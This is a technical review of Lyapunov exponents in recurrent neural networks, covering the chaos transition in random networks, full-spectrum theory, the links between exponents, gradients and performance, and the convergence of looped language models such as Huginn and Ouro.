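Retraining the same architecture can also change the result. Kvalsund and Stovold's three networks differed only in their random seeds, and all learned to maintain the gecko. One settled into a simple cycle and had a largest exponent of about zero, while the other two, with the slightly negative values, moved in more complicated ways. An exponent from one trained network is therefore weak evidence about its architecture.

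### The sum check

As in the hand calculation for the QR method, the sum of all the exponents must equal the average of ln |det M(n)| along the trajectory.

This sum takes little computation for the simple recurrent network with tanh units. There, ln |det M(n)| is the logarithm of the absolute value of the weight matrix's determinant, plus the sum of the logarithms of the tanh slopes. The determinant needs to be calculated only once.

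In the continuous-time model that Engelken and colleagues study, the exponents of a large network average −1 per time constant, so those of a 1,000-unit network should add up to about −1,000. Simulating the model with a time step of 0.1 time constants shifts the predicted average to ln(0.9)/0.1 ≈ −1.05. A check on the sum of the estimated exponents should therefore use the Jacobian determinant of the discrete-time map that the computer runs.

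For a system in continuous time, the trace of the matrix of derivatives replaces the logarithm of the determinant. In the Lorenz system with its standard parameters, the trace is −10 − 1 − 8/3 ≈ −13.67 at every state. Kvalsund and Stovold give the system's known exponents alongside their own estimates:

| | First | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known values | 0.906 | 0 | −14.573 | −13.67 |
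| Estimates | 1.005 | 0.003 | −14.953 | −13.95 |

The precision reportedly depends on the floating-point arithmetic and the length of the run. But a short run can't explain the error in the sum of the exponents, because the trace of the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so the sum should be right after any number of steps. More likely causes are the integration step, the size of the perturbations or the way the code makes them perpendicular. The sum is only 2% off while the largest exponent is 11% too high, so a small error in the sum doesn't guarantee a small error in the largest exponent.

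The sum can also be correct when the run is too short. In the earlier hand calculation, the estimates after three steps were 0.55 and −0.55. They add up to zero, as they should, but the true values are ±0.69.

The check also needs the full spectrum and a nonzero determinant. Inactive ReLU units or a loop that normalizes its whole state can make the determinant zero. The main obstacle for language models is their size. Farid lists computing the full Lyapunov spectrum of a language model as an open problem, although he considers QR methods feasible for models as small as GPT-2.

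### What a credible report should state

- **State and step:** everything the state contains, whether a step is a layer, a loop or a token, and which inputs the compared runs share.
- **Growth rate:** whether it applies to typical or worst-case perturbations, with the distance measure and the order of averaging.
- **Length of the run:** the warm-up, the number of measured steps and, for a looped model, the number of loops in training.
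- **Precision:** the number format, the perturbation sizes tried and the rounding floor. A fitted slope also needs a plot of the logarithm of the distance that marks the fitted range.
- **Variation:** the number of prompts, starting states and trained networks, and the spread of exponents across them.
- **Checks:** the results for a system with known exponents, for a longer run and for exact derivatives where they are available, plus the sum check if the spectrum is complete.

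## When is a recurrent network chaotic?

A large random recurrent network with no input is chaotic when its coupling strength g, which sets the size of its weights, exceeds 1. Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers published this result in 1988. It holds for Gaussian weights and a tanh-like activation function, in the limit of infinitely many units. Heavy-tailed weights, gates and external input change this threshold.

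### The 1988 model

The original network runs in continuous time:

dx(i)/dt = −x(i) + Σ J(i,j) tanh(x(j)).

The term −x(i) is a leak that pulls each unit back towards zero, and time is measured in units of the leak's time constant. The weights J(i,j) are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N. Their independence matters because symmetric weights would rule out chaos. If J(i,j) always equalled J(j,i), the network would steadily lower an energy and settle at a fixed point, as Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018) point out in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*.

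The silent state, in which every x(i) is zero, is always a fixed point. The slope of tanh there is 1, so the growth of perturbations depends only on the weight matrix. For large N, the eigenvalues of such a matrix evenly fill a disk of radius g in the complex plane, a result known as the circular law. All perturbations of the silent state die out when g is below 1, but some grow when g is above 1.

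An unstable fixed point doesn't prove chaos, because the network could still settle at another fixed point or into a cycle. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers used a mean-field theory to rule this out for infinitely large networks. Each unit's input is a sum of very many small, nearly independent terms, so they treated it as a random Gaussian signal. The units' responses to this signal must add up to a signal with the same statistics. Above g = 1, the only stable solution fluctuates irregularly forever and has a positive largest exponent. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) notes that earlier examples of chaos in many dimensions, such as billiards with many particles, had no such smooth transition from regular to chaotic motion.

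### The exponent without a leak

The calculation is simplest for the network without a leak, x(n+1) = Jφ(x(n)), where φ is the activation function. One step turns a perturbation v into a new one whose ith entry is

Σ J(i,j) φ′(x(j)) v(j).

Now square this sum and average over the random weights. Products of two different weights average to zero, while each squared weight averages to g²/N. The mean squared entry of the new perturbation is therefore g² times the average of φ′(x(j))² v(j)² over the units. In a large network, the size of v(j) is practically independent of the slope at unit j, so this average splits into two factors. Each step multiplies the mean squared perturbation by g²⟨φ′²⟩, where ⟨φ′²⟩ is the mean squared slope, and

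λ1 = ½ ln(g²⟨φ′²⟩).

The factor ½ converts the growth of squared lengths into the growth of lengths. Clark credits this formula to Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster, who published it in 1992.

Averaging before taking the logarithm usually gives too high an exponent. It doesn't here because the average is over the units of one network, and with infinitely many units that average is the same at every step. The network also reuses the same weights at every step, but the effect of a unit's past output on that unit through the rest of the network vanishes as N grows.

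To find the mean squared slope, we need the distribution of the states. Each x(i) is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance q must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so q = g²⟨φ²⟩. For tanh, this equation needs numerical integration. The similar function φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), which also has slope 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1, has closed forms:

⟨φ²⟩ = (2/π) arcsin(πq/(2 + πq)) and ⟨φ′²⟩ = 1/√(1 + πq).

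At g = 2, the condition becomes q = (8/π) arcsin(πq/(2 + πq)). Iterating the right-hand side from any positive guess gives q ≈ 2.29. The mean squared slope is about 0.35, so each step multiplies the mean squared perturbation by 4 × 0.35 ≈ 1.40. This gives λ1 ≈ ½ ln 1.40 ≈ 0.17, which means a small perturbation doubles in length about every four steps.

| g | Variance of the state | Mean squared slope | λ1 per step |
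|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.84 | +0.005 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 0.35 | +0.17 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 0.12 | +0.56 |

Estimating the rate from the eigenvalues at the silent state gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at g = 2, four times the actual rate. The actual rate is lower because stronger weights also push the units onto the flat parts of φ, which offsets most of the extra amplification.

### The exponent with a leak

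With a leak, each unit retains some of its recent input. Its slopes at nearby times are therefore correlated, and a single average is no longer enough. The 1988 calculation uses C(τ), the average product of a unit's slopes at two moments a time τ apart. It gives

λ1 = −1 + √(1 − E0),

where E0 is the lowest energy of a quantum particle in the potential 1 − g²C(τ), with the time lag τ in the role of position.

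This formula leads to a short proof of chaos. One known solution of the quantum equation is the derivative of the activity's autocorrelation with respect to τ, and its energy is exactly zero. An autocorrelation peaks at τ = 0, so its derivative changes sign there. The lowest-energy solution never changes sign, so it must be a different solution, and its energy E0 must be below zero. The formula then gives a positive λ1. Irregular activity that becomes uncorrelated with its past is therefore always chaotic in this model.

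Just above the transition, λ1 is approximately (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1 it is 0.005 per time constant, so a perturbation takes about 140 time constants to double.

*Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that whether chaos sets in gradually or suddenly depends on the sign of the activation function's third derivative at zero. For tanh this derivative is −2, so the slope is greatest at zero and falls as activity grows, and the onset is gradual. If the slope rises with activity instead, chaos can appear suddenly, with an exponent already well above zero. Kadmon and Sompolinsky found in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) that large networks with sufficiently sharp activation functions have no threshold and are chaotic at every coupling strength.

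### How many directions are unstable

The number of independent perturbations that grow equals the number of positive exponents, so the largest exponent alone isn't enough to determine it. In 1988, Sompolinsky and colleagues argued that this number should be proportional to N, the number of neurons. Engelken and colleagues confirmed this numerically by computing full spectra with the QR method.

The exponents of networks of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against rank divided by N, the number of units. Doubling the number of units therefore doubles the number of exponents in every range of values, a property called extensive chaos. It is common in systems made of many weakly interacting parts, such as a large volume of turbulent fluid. But a network in which every unit connects to every other has no such parts, and some globally coupled systems lack the property.

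Two other quantities then grow in proportion to N as well. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension is the precise form of the estimate of attractor dimension from running sums of exponents:

D = j + (λ1 + … + λj)/|λ(j+1)|,

where j is the largest number of leading exponents whose sum is not negative. James Kaplan and James Yorke conjectured that D equals the attractor's information dimension, which describes how trajectories fill the attractor at ever finer resolution. Mathematicians have proved this only in special cases. The other quantity is the entropy rate, the rate at which the motion reveals information about the starting state. Where it differs from the sum of the positive exponents, it is always smaller.

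Engelken and colleagues give an approximation for networks without a leak, just above the transition, that shows how all this works:

λi ≈ λ1 + ½ ln(1 − i/N).

For the erf network at g = 1.1, λ1 is about 0.0054. The exponents λi reach zero at i/N ≈ 0.011, and their running sum returns to zero at i/N ≈ 0.021. A network of 100,000 units would have about 1,070 positive exponents and an attractor of about 2,100 dimensions. The positive exponents would add up to about 2.9, or roughly 4 bits of information per step. In a network of a million units, all three quantities would be ten times larger.

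Engelken and colleagues found that in the continuous-time tanh network at g = 10, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension both grew linearly with N over two orders of magnitude. They then varied g in networks of 1,000 units, averaging over 20 networks. The dimension rose from zero at the transition, peaked below 100 (10% of N) and then declined slightly. The largest exponent, λ1, kept rising with g, so a larger λ1 doesn't always mean a higher-dimensional attractor.

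The unstable directions involve many units. Engelken and colleagues measured how evenly the fastest-growing perturbation was spread across units and found that the effective number taking part was about N/3, whatever the coupling strength.

The leak has a large effect on the spectrum. At g = 10, replacing continuous time with increasingly large time steps changed λ1 only moderately, but it greatly increased the number of positive exponents, the entropy rate and the dimension. It also made the most negative exponents much more negative. With a leak, a saturated unit still carries part of its old value forward, much like a skip connection in a deep network, whereas without one it passes on almost nothing. Results for the continuous-time model therefore don't apply directly to a recurrent network that replaces its whole state at every step.

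### Clark's calculation of the full spectrum

Until recently, theorists could calculate the full spectrum only in special cases, such as the silent state or very strong coupling. Clark's October 2026 paper derives it for any coupling strength in the limit of large N by turning the calculation into a counting problem.

Multiplying every Jacobian by the constant e⁻ˢ lowers every exponent by s. (With Clark's time units, the constant also depends on the time step.) Exponents that were below s become negative, so perturbations along their directions decay. If we can count the decaying directions for every s, we know how many exponents lie below each value, which determines the whole spectrum.

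Clark counts them by adding a kick w to the perturbation at one moment and looking for a history of the perturbation that stays small in both the distant past and the distant future. Suppose the shifted Jacobian doubles the first component of a two-component perturbation and halves the second, and let the kick be (a, b). Any first component left after the kick would grow forever, so the first component must be −a just before the kick, which cancels it. One step earlier it was −a/2, before that −a/4, and so on back toward zero. The second component is zero until the kick sets it to b, and then it halves at each step. Immediately after the kick, the perturbation is therefore (0, b).

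The kick (a, b) has thus become (0, b), its part in the decaying direction. The matrix that does this has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and its diagonal entries sum to 1, the number of decaying directions. For N units and Jacobians that change at every step, the diagonal sum of the response to a kick still equals the number of exponents below s, provided that no exponent equals s exactly.

This identity is exact for a network of any finite size, but the response is still that of N coupled units. Clark reduces it to a problem about one unit in two steps:

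1. Replace the search for the small history with a least-squares problem that has a small penalty η² on the size of the perturbation. Its solution obeys two coupled equations, one running forward in time and one backward.
2. Add a single unit to a very large network and work out how the network reacts back on it. Only averages over the network survive, and they must match the averages for the added unit.

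The slopes of the single unit come from the 1988 mean-field theory. The remaining equations have no closed-form solution in the chaotic regime, so Clark solves them numerically while lowering η towards zero.

The result depends on an unproved exchange of limits. The exact count requires taking η to zero at a fixed network size before letting the network grow, but the single-unit calculation lets the network grow first. Clark assumes both orders give the same answer, as physicists routinely do in random-matrix theory, and leaves a proof to others.

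The evidence for the assumption is good. Clark compared the theory with spectra from networks of 4,096 units at g = 3 and g = 5, using four time steps from 0.05 to 0.5. The predicted curves closely matched the simulated exponents, and the predicted attractor dimension and entropy rate also matched over a range of g. Close to the transition, Clark used the median of five networks with 8,192 or 16,384 units, because a network of 4,096 units has only a few positive exponents there. The theory also analytically reproduces the circular-law spectrum at the silent state and the known values of λ1 with and without a leak.

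By Clark's account, AI models did much of this work. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, produced the first derivation after one prompt and 100 minutes of independent work, in a session where it had already derived other results about random networks. That version relied on an existing theorem about determinants of infinite matrices, which Clark found hard to interpret. He then worked with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the simpler counting argument. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code, made all the figures, checked the steps numerically and drafted some technical passages.

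One model therefore wrote both the program that solves the theory and the simulations that test it, so both could contain the same error. I think such an error is unlikely to have changed the main result, given the analytical checks and the agreement with trends that Engelken and colleagues had found earlier with their own code. An independent implementation would still be useful.

### Heavy-tailed weights

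Gaussian weights are all of similar size, while a heavy-tailed distribution produces a few that are much larger than the rest. Measurements suggest that the strengths of connections between neurons in the brain are heavy-tailed. Xie and colleagues drew weights from a family of distributions with a parameter α, where α = 2 gives Gaussian weights and smaller values make very large weights more common.

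Earlier mean-field theory predicted that infinite tanh networks with α = 1 are chaotic at any positive coupling strength. Xie and colleagues show that finite networks do have a threshold, which for α below 2 falls in proportion to 1/(ln N)^(1/α) as the number of units, N, grows. At α = 1, going from a thousand units to a million should roughly halve it. The threshold falls because a larger sample of weights contains more extreme ones, which keep raising the network's typical amplification. With Gaussian weights, the threshold quickly settles at a fixed value as the network grows.

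The derivation makes an important simplification by drawing new weights at every step, whereas a real recurrent network keeps the same weights. In simulations of the linearized network with fixed weights, the threshold varied considerably between networks but clustered around the prediction, more tightly in larger networks.

Xie and colleagues also measured exponents in networks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 units. With heavier tails, λ1 rose more slowly as coupling strength increased, so the network stayed close to the transition over a wider range of coupling strengths, but its Kaplan–Yorke dimension near the transition was lower. For α below 1, the network became stable again at large coupling strengths.

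Each exponent is an average over only the last 100 of 3,000 steps, which is short for finding where it crosses zero. If the tracked vector started with only about 1/√1000 of its length along a single fastest-growing direction, the average would be too low by about 0.035 per step, and the measured threshold would be too high. The comparison between distributions is more convincing than the exact thresholds.

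### Gates

Gates are learned factors between 0 and 1 that multiply signals inside a network, as in LSTMs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added two kinds to the 1988 model. An output gate scales the signal a unit sends to the others, and an update gate scales how fast the unit changes.

In a silent network without biases, each output gate equals ½, which halves the effective weights, so the silent state becomes unstable at g = 2 instead of 1. The update gate doesn't move this point, but it slows the dynamics. A unit whose update gate is nearly closed keeps its value, and a perturbation to that value neither grows nor shrinks much. As the update gates become more like on–off switches, more exponents move close to zero. In the limit of perfect switches, with the output gates held constant, the network is only marginally stable between g = 2 and about 6.2, and fast chaos begins above that range.

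Sharp output gates can produce chaos even where the silent state is stable. Between g ≈ 1.63 and 2, making the output gates steeper causes the largest exponent to jump from negative to positive. Small perturbations of silence still die out, so testing only the stability of the silent state would miss the chaos, but a network that starts with enough activity behaves chaotically. In a finite network this is transient chaos, because the activity eventually falls silent. The transient gets longer as the network grows, so a simulation of a large network may stop before the activity dies out.

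### External input

Input that varies over time usually suppresses chaos by lowering the conditional exponent, which compares two copies of the network with the same input.

The formula for the network without a leak still applies if each unit receives independent Gaussian noise at every step, with the noise adding its variance to q. At g = 2, the exponent of the erf network reaches zero when the mean squared slope has fallen to ¼, which happens at q = 15/π ≈ 4.77. The network's own signals contribute 2.75 of this variance, so the noise must contribute the other 2.02. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is therefore enough to stop the chaos, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the network's states without noise, about 1.5.

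Engelken and colleagues found the same trend in continuous-time networks of 1,000 units. Stronger noise steadily lowered the largest exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension, until none of the exponents were positive. They attribute this to the input pushing more units into saturation and also making successive Jacobians less alike, so that a direction that grows at one moment is less likely to keep growing. A stable network's activity still looks irregular because it follows the irregular input.

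Constant input, by contrast, can either suppress chaos or cause it. In the gated networks of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, it suppressed chaos at g = 3, but near the sudden transition it made a stable network strongly chaotic. Whether a recurrent network with fixed weights is chaotic can therefore depend on its current input.

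## Do exponents predict how well a network trains and performs?

Exponents are a good guide to one part of training, namely how much a network can learn from inputs that arrived many steps before the error they caused. They are a weaker guide to final performance, and the best exponent value depends on the task.

### Gradients use the same Jacobians

Recurrent networks usually learn by backpropagation through time. The network processes a sequence, a loss function measures its error, and the chain rule works backwards to find how the loss changes with each earlier state. Let p be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the state x(n). The derivatives with respect to x(0) are then

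M(0)ᵀM(1)ᵀ…M(n−1)ᵀp = (M(n−1)…M(1)M(0))ᵀp,

where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The product in brackets is the one that carries a perturbation forward from x(0) to x(n). A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the largest factor by which a run can stretch a perturbation is also the largest factor by which backpropagation can stretch a gradient.

However, the vectors that grow can differ between perturbations and gradients. Suppose a step multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). The perturbation (1, 0) halves in one step. The gradient (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 4) when propagated back through the step, because the first number after the step depends strongly on the second number before it.

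Over 100 steps, an exponent of +0.05 multiplies a gradient by e⁵ ≈ 148, and an exponent of −0.05 multiplies it by about 0.0067. These problems are called exploding and vanishing gradients.

A network with vanishing gradients still learns, but mostly from recent inputs. The network uses the same weights at every step, so the gradient for each weight is a sum with one contribution per step. If the contributions differ only by the growth factor, the most recent 20 of 100 steps supply about 64% of the total at an exponent of −0.05, and the oldest 20 supply the same share at +0.05.

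Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, notes that the link between gradients and Lyapunov exponents is rigorous only in the infinite-time limit, but recurrent networks often rely on transients. The finite-time exponents are the relevant ones for a training sequence of fixed length.

### Learning from chaotic data

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that a network's loss gradients stay bounded as sequences get longer if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle. If it has a chaotic attractor, the gradients diverge for almost every trajectory that approaches the attractor. The proof covers standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and two other common designs, so gates don't prevent the divergence.

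To reproduce a chaotic system such as the weather, a trained network needs a positive exponent, which makes its gradients explode. Constraining the network to keep its gradients from exploding also prevents it from being chaotic.

Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore changed the training method instead of the network. Every τ steps, they replaced the network's state with one calculated from the data, a technique called teacher forcing. This cuts the Jacobian product and puts the trajectory back on course. They recommend an interval of about

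τ = ln 2/λ,

the time in which a small error doubles, with λ estimated from the data before training. For temperature measurements from Jena in Germany, λ is about 0.017 per step, which gives τ ≈ 41.

The trained networks were judged by the shape of their attractors and the frequencies in their output, because predictions of individual values soon fail for any chaotic system. For an LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, forcing every 30 steps worked well, while every 5 steps was too frequent and every 200 too infrequent. If errors double in about 30 steps, they grow about a hundredfold in 200.

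Two simpler remedies did much worse. One was gradient clipping, which rescales gradients to a fixed size. The other cut the sequence into windows of the same length τ but started each window from zero or from the network's own last state. Correcting the state therefore matters, not just shortening the Jacobian product.

Mikhaeil and colleagues don't claim a full solution. Later work, including *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023), develops teacher forcing further. One generalization partially corrects the state at every step, so that the next step receives (1 − α) times the network's own state plus α times the state from the data. This multiplies each Jacobian in the gradient by 1 − α, which lowers every exponent along that trajectory by −ln(1 − α). An α of about 0.05 offsets an exponent of 0.05. A larger α makes gradients less likely to explode but trains the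 network less on running without corrections.

### Predicting performance from the spectrum

Vogt and colleagues compared the spectra of trained LSTMs with their validation loss, the error on data not used in training. They trained 60 networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using random learning rates and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had a lower loss. They also trained 30 networks to predict human movement, using different sizes of initial weights. For these networks, the mean exponent was the better indicator, and those with a higher mean had a lower loss.

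The researchers had expected this difference. Text prediction may need only one slowly decaying direction to carry information over many steps, whereas movement data have many dimensions. But the evidence consists of scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and the exponents leave out the LSTM's cell state. The exponents also come from trained networks, so successful training may have produced the favourable exponents rather than resulted from them.

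In a larger test, *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022) used a second network to extract useful features from the spectra. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them, to reconstruct each spectrum and predict the loss of the corresponding recurrent network.

Their three tasks were generating a signal made of four sine waves, the *War and Peace* task, and recognizing handwritten digits from images presented row by row. For each task, they divided the networks into accurate and inaccurate ones and tried to tell the two groups apart from their spectra. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of accurate networks that were found with the share of selected networks that were accurate. A perfect score is 1.

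| Task | Networks | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1,200 | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Text | 1,200 | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Digits | 1,600 | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

Half of the networks in the text and digit tasks counted as accurate, so selecting half at random would score about 0.5. The largest exponent was therefore a good predictor for text but barely better than chance for digits. The learned features made a large difference only for digits.

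On the digit task, predictions made from the learned features before any training identified 94% of the networks that would end up accurate. Of the networks predicted to be accurate, 77% were, for an F1 score of 0.85. The mean exponent scored 0.71, not much more than the 0.67 from predicting that every network would be accurate. After 10% of training, the features scored 0.89, while a low loss identified only 17% of the networks that would end up accurate. By halfway through training, the loss was as good a predictor as the features.

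This is impressive, but the autoencoder could have succeeded partly by recognizing each network's architecture, which doesn't change during training. The digit networks came from eight architectures, with 200 networks each. Some architectures have distinctive spectra, and no standard recurrent network reached high accuracy. However, Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman report that accurate and inaccurate networks separate within the other seven architectures. Comparing the autoencoder with a predictor given only the architecture and initial weight scale would show how much the spectrum adds.

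The examples also include four architectures whose exponents all lie near zero. One, a network of coupled oscillators, had about ten times the loss of the other three. A GRU (a gated network similar to an LSTM) did well even though about half its exponents were well below zero.

### Pushing exponents towards zero

To find out whether exponents affect training, one has to change them and see what happens. Engelken did this with gradient flossing, which adds a phase of training with the loss

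λ1² + λ2² + … + λk².

The method computes the exponents with QR factorizations and differentiates through the whole calculation, including the factorizations. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the first k exponents are close to zero.

Adjusting several exponents matters because λ1 alone doesn't determine how many directions an error signal can propagate along back through time. The ratio between the largest and the mth singular value grows roughly like exp((λ1 − λm)n) over n steps. With λ1 = 0 and λm = −0.05, an error signal along the mth direction is about 148 times weaker after 100 steps than one along the first.

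Engelken tested flossing on networks of 80 tanh units. In one task, the network received a random stream of zeros and ones and had to report whether the inputs from d/2 and d steps earlier differed. Without flossing, accuracy fell to chance once the delay d reached 40. Flossing before training let the network handle longer delays, but accuracy still fell to chance at d = 70. With further flossing during training, accuracy was above 80% at that delay.

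The gradients changed as the theory predicts. Two networks at d = 70 were identical except that only one was flossed. In the unflossed network, the gradient with respect to the starting state fell below 10⁻⁶. In the other, each round of flossing raised it above 10⁻². The gradient dropped again between rounds but later recovered, and accuracy rose above chance only after that recovery. Engelken saw the same order of events in many networks.

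Constraining the Jacobians of single steps, or the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, didn't give the same improvement. This suggests the benefit comes from the product of Jacobians over many steps, which also depends on how their directions align.

Accuracy fell when Engelken repeated flossing throughout training. This is probably because the task requires the network to forget inputs older than d steps, while perturbations persist indefinitely when the exponents are zero. The experiments used only small networks and artificial tasks.

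### Self-attention in a loop

In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied networks that solved Sudoku puzzles in 16 passes through one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets tokens exchange information. They varied the step size, the input scale and the size of some weights, then plotted test accuracy against the networks' Lyapunov exponents.

Only networks whose largest exponent was near zero reached high accuracy, and for the most successful ones it was about +0.1. All of them had normalization layers, which limit how much a pass can amplify a perturbation when the tokens' vectors are long. Networks with symmetric weights, which lower an energy at each step, had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

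Tomihari and Karakida trained the networks without normalization, and those with symmetric weights, for only one epoch (one pass through the training data) because longer training was unstable. They trained the networks with normalization for up to 100 epochs on Sudoku, so the difference in accuracy may largely reflect how long each kind could train.

They also calculated the exponents over 16 passes for a single randomly chosen input. Over that many passes, an exponent of +0.1 means that the fastest-growing perturbation becomes about five times larger. Non-normal growth or a different choice of units could produce an increase of that size, so it is poor evidence of chaos.

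They also tested an extra loss that pushes the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1. For models trained on easier Sudokus and tested on harder ones, this loss improved accuracy, especially in a looped model built from coupled oscillators. A different penalty, designed to make the network behave more as if it had an energy function, reduced accuracy.

The first penalty limits how much each weight matrix can amplify its input, but it doesn't set the loop's exponent. Its success therefore shows that controlling amplification helps these models, not that an exponent near zero made them accurate.

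### The edge of chaos

The edge-of-chaos claim is that networks compute best near the boundary between stable and chaotic behaviour, where signals neither die out nor explode. For the random network without input, this boundary is at g = 1. The results for text prediction and Sudoku fit the claim, but they are correlations, and the results for some of the other architectures do not fit it.

Flossing is better evidence because it changes the exponents directly. It supports a narrower claim, that bringing exponents close to zero early in training helps gradient descent connect events far apart in time. The gradients in those experiments were vanishing, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a slightly chaotic network would have learned worse.

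A network can perform a task with a long delay even if its long-run exponent is negative. Suppose it must repeat each input d steps later. It can store the last d inputs in a row of d units, moving each one along by one place at every step and dropping the oldest. A perturbation keeps its size until it reaches the end of the row and then disappears, so the FTLE over fewer than d steps is zero, but the long-run exponent is minus infinity.

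For many simple computations, the task determines the exponent. A running total, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), weights every input equally and has an exponent of exactly zero. A running average that gives recent inputs more weight, h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + 0.1x(t), has an exponent of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. Raising that exponent to zero would stop the network from forgetting old inputs.

Contraction is also necessary when different starting states should lead to the same result, as when an associative memory restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Stability training for looped language models is often meant to produce contraction too. But a network that has to imitate the Lorenz system on its own must be chaotic.

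The best exponent before training can also differ from the best one after training. Earlier work on the signal task used by Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman found that training succeeds most consistently when the random network starts out weakly chaotic, with g between 1.2 and 1.5. The target is a regular combination of four sine waves, so training has to suppress this initial chaos.

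## Do looped language models converge or amplify perturbations?

Only some looped language models converge. In Huginn, one of the two open models that researchers have studied most, the hidden state settles at a fixed point on almost every input tested. In Ouro, the other, the hidden state keeps changing, and small perturbations of it appear to grow.

### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. The first two layers encode the prompt, the next four run repeatedly as a block, normally 32 times, and the last two turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. The state starts as random noise. At the start of every pass through the block, a learned matrix mixes the current state with the encoded prompt, a step called input injection.

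Ouro-1.4B loops through its whole stack of 24 layers, four times in its standard form. It has no input injection, so the prompt enters only through the token embeddings at the start of the loop. A normalization at the end of each pass fixes the size of the token vectors, so the state can't grow without bound.

Contraction affects the two designs differently. The map h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) converges to 0 from every starting state, so if the prompt is the starting state, its effect disappears. The map h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + e also converges to the same point from every starting state, but that point is 2e, which depends on the prompt e. Huginn can therefore contract in every direction and still give different prompts different answers. If Ouro's loop contracted from every starting state to a single fixed point, it would eventually give the same answer to all prompts of the same length, though four passes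 may be too few for this to matter.

### The spectra of the two models

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, classifies Ouro-1.4B as mildly chaotic and Huginn as converging in all dimensions. The abstract gives no exponent values, loop counts or prompts, so readers can't tell from it how mild the chaos is.

The abstract's claim about Ouro covers only the measured finite-time dynamics. Over Ouro's four trained loops, an exponent of +0.1 would stretch a perturbation by a factor of only 1.5, which would be even weaker evidence of chaos than the fivefold growth in the Sudoku networks. Growth sustained over hundreds of loops would be stronger evidence, but it would describe the model far outside the range it was trained for.

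The study also splits the exponent into contributions from each part of the loop. In both models, large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In Ouro, they are spread over 25 parts, presumably its 24 layers and the final normalization. The late layers stretch some directions much more than others, while the normalization rescales directions by nearly the same factor, and together they produce a wide spectrum. In Huginn, the injection matrix and the first layer of the loop account for almost all of the cancellation.

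When two large contributions to the exponent nearly cancel, a small change in either can flip its sign. For example, if one part contributes +3.00 and another −2.95, the exponent is +0.05, but a 2% smaller expansion would make it −0.01. Input injection therefore doesn't guarantee convergence by itself. In Huginn, the balance between expansion and contraction seems robust in practice. The largest exponent at eight training checkpoints shows that the convergent behaviour appeared early and persisted.

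### Cycles of fixed points

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues tracked the states themselves instead of the gaps between them. They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K and measured how far each layer's output in each loop was from its output in loop 128. The outputs of three models settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

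| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Settled within 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted into a looped one.

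The state of a converged model still changes within each pass, because each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 3. The number settles at 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second, so it keeps alternating between 3 and 6. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the state is the same after every complete pass, it is also the same each time it leaves any particular layer.

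The long-run exponent per pass is the same whichever layer one measures after. In the example, a perturbation halves with each pass whether one records the numbers near 3 or those near 6.

The two studies agree about both models, although they measure different things. The distance to a later state shows only whether one trajectory settles, and a trajectory that never settles could still cycle steadily with an exponent of zero. The drift shows that Ouro does not converge within 128 loops, and the spectrum shows that nearby states also separate.

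Both models were run for up to 128 loops, which is four times the usual number in Huginn's training but 32 times the number in Ouro's, so the comparison between them is uneven. Over eight loops, Ouro's attention patterns were very similar from one loop to the next, even though its state had not converged. This supports the argument in *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* that such similarity can't distinguish slow convergence from chaos.

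Cosine similarity can be just as misleading, because successive states can point in almost the same direction while the state grows without bound. Blayney and colleagues observed this in an untrained loop without injection that normalized only the inputs to its layers. As the state grew, each update changed its direction less. For example, adding a vector of length 1 to a state of length 100 turns it by at most about 0.6°.

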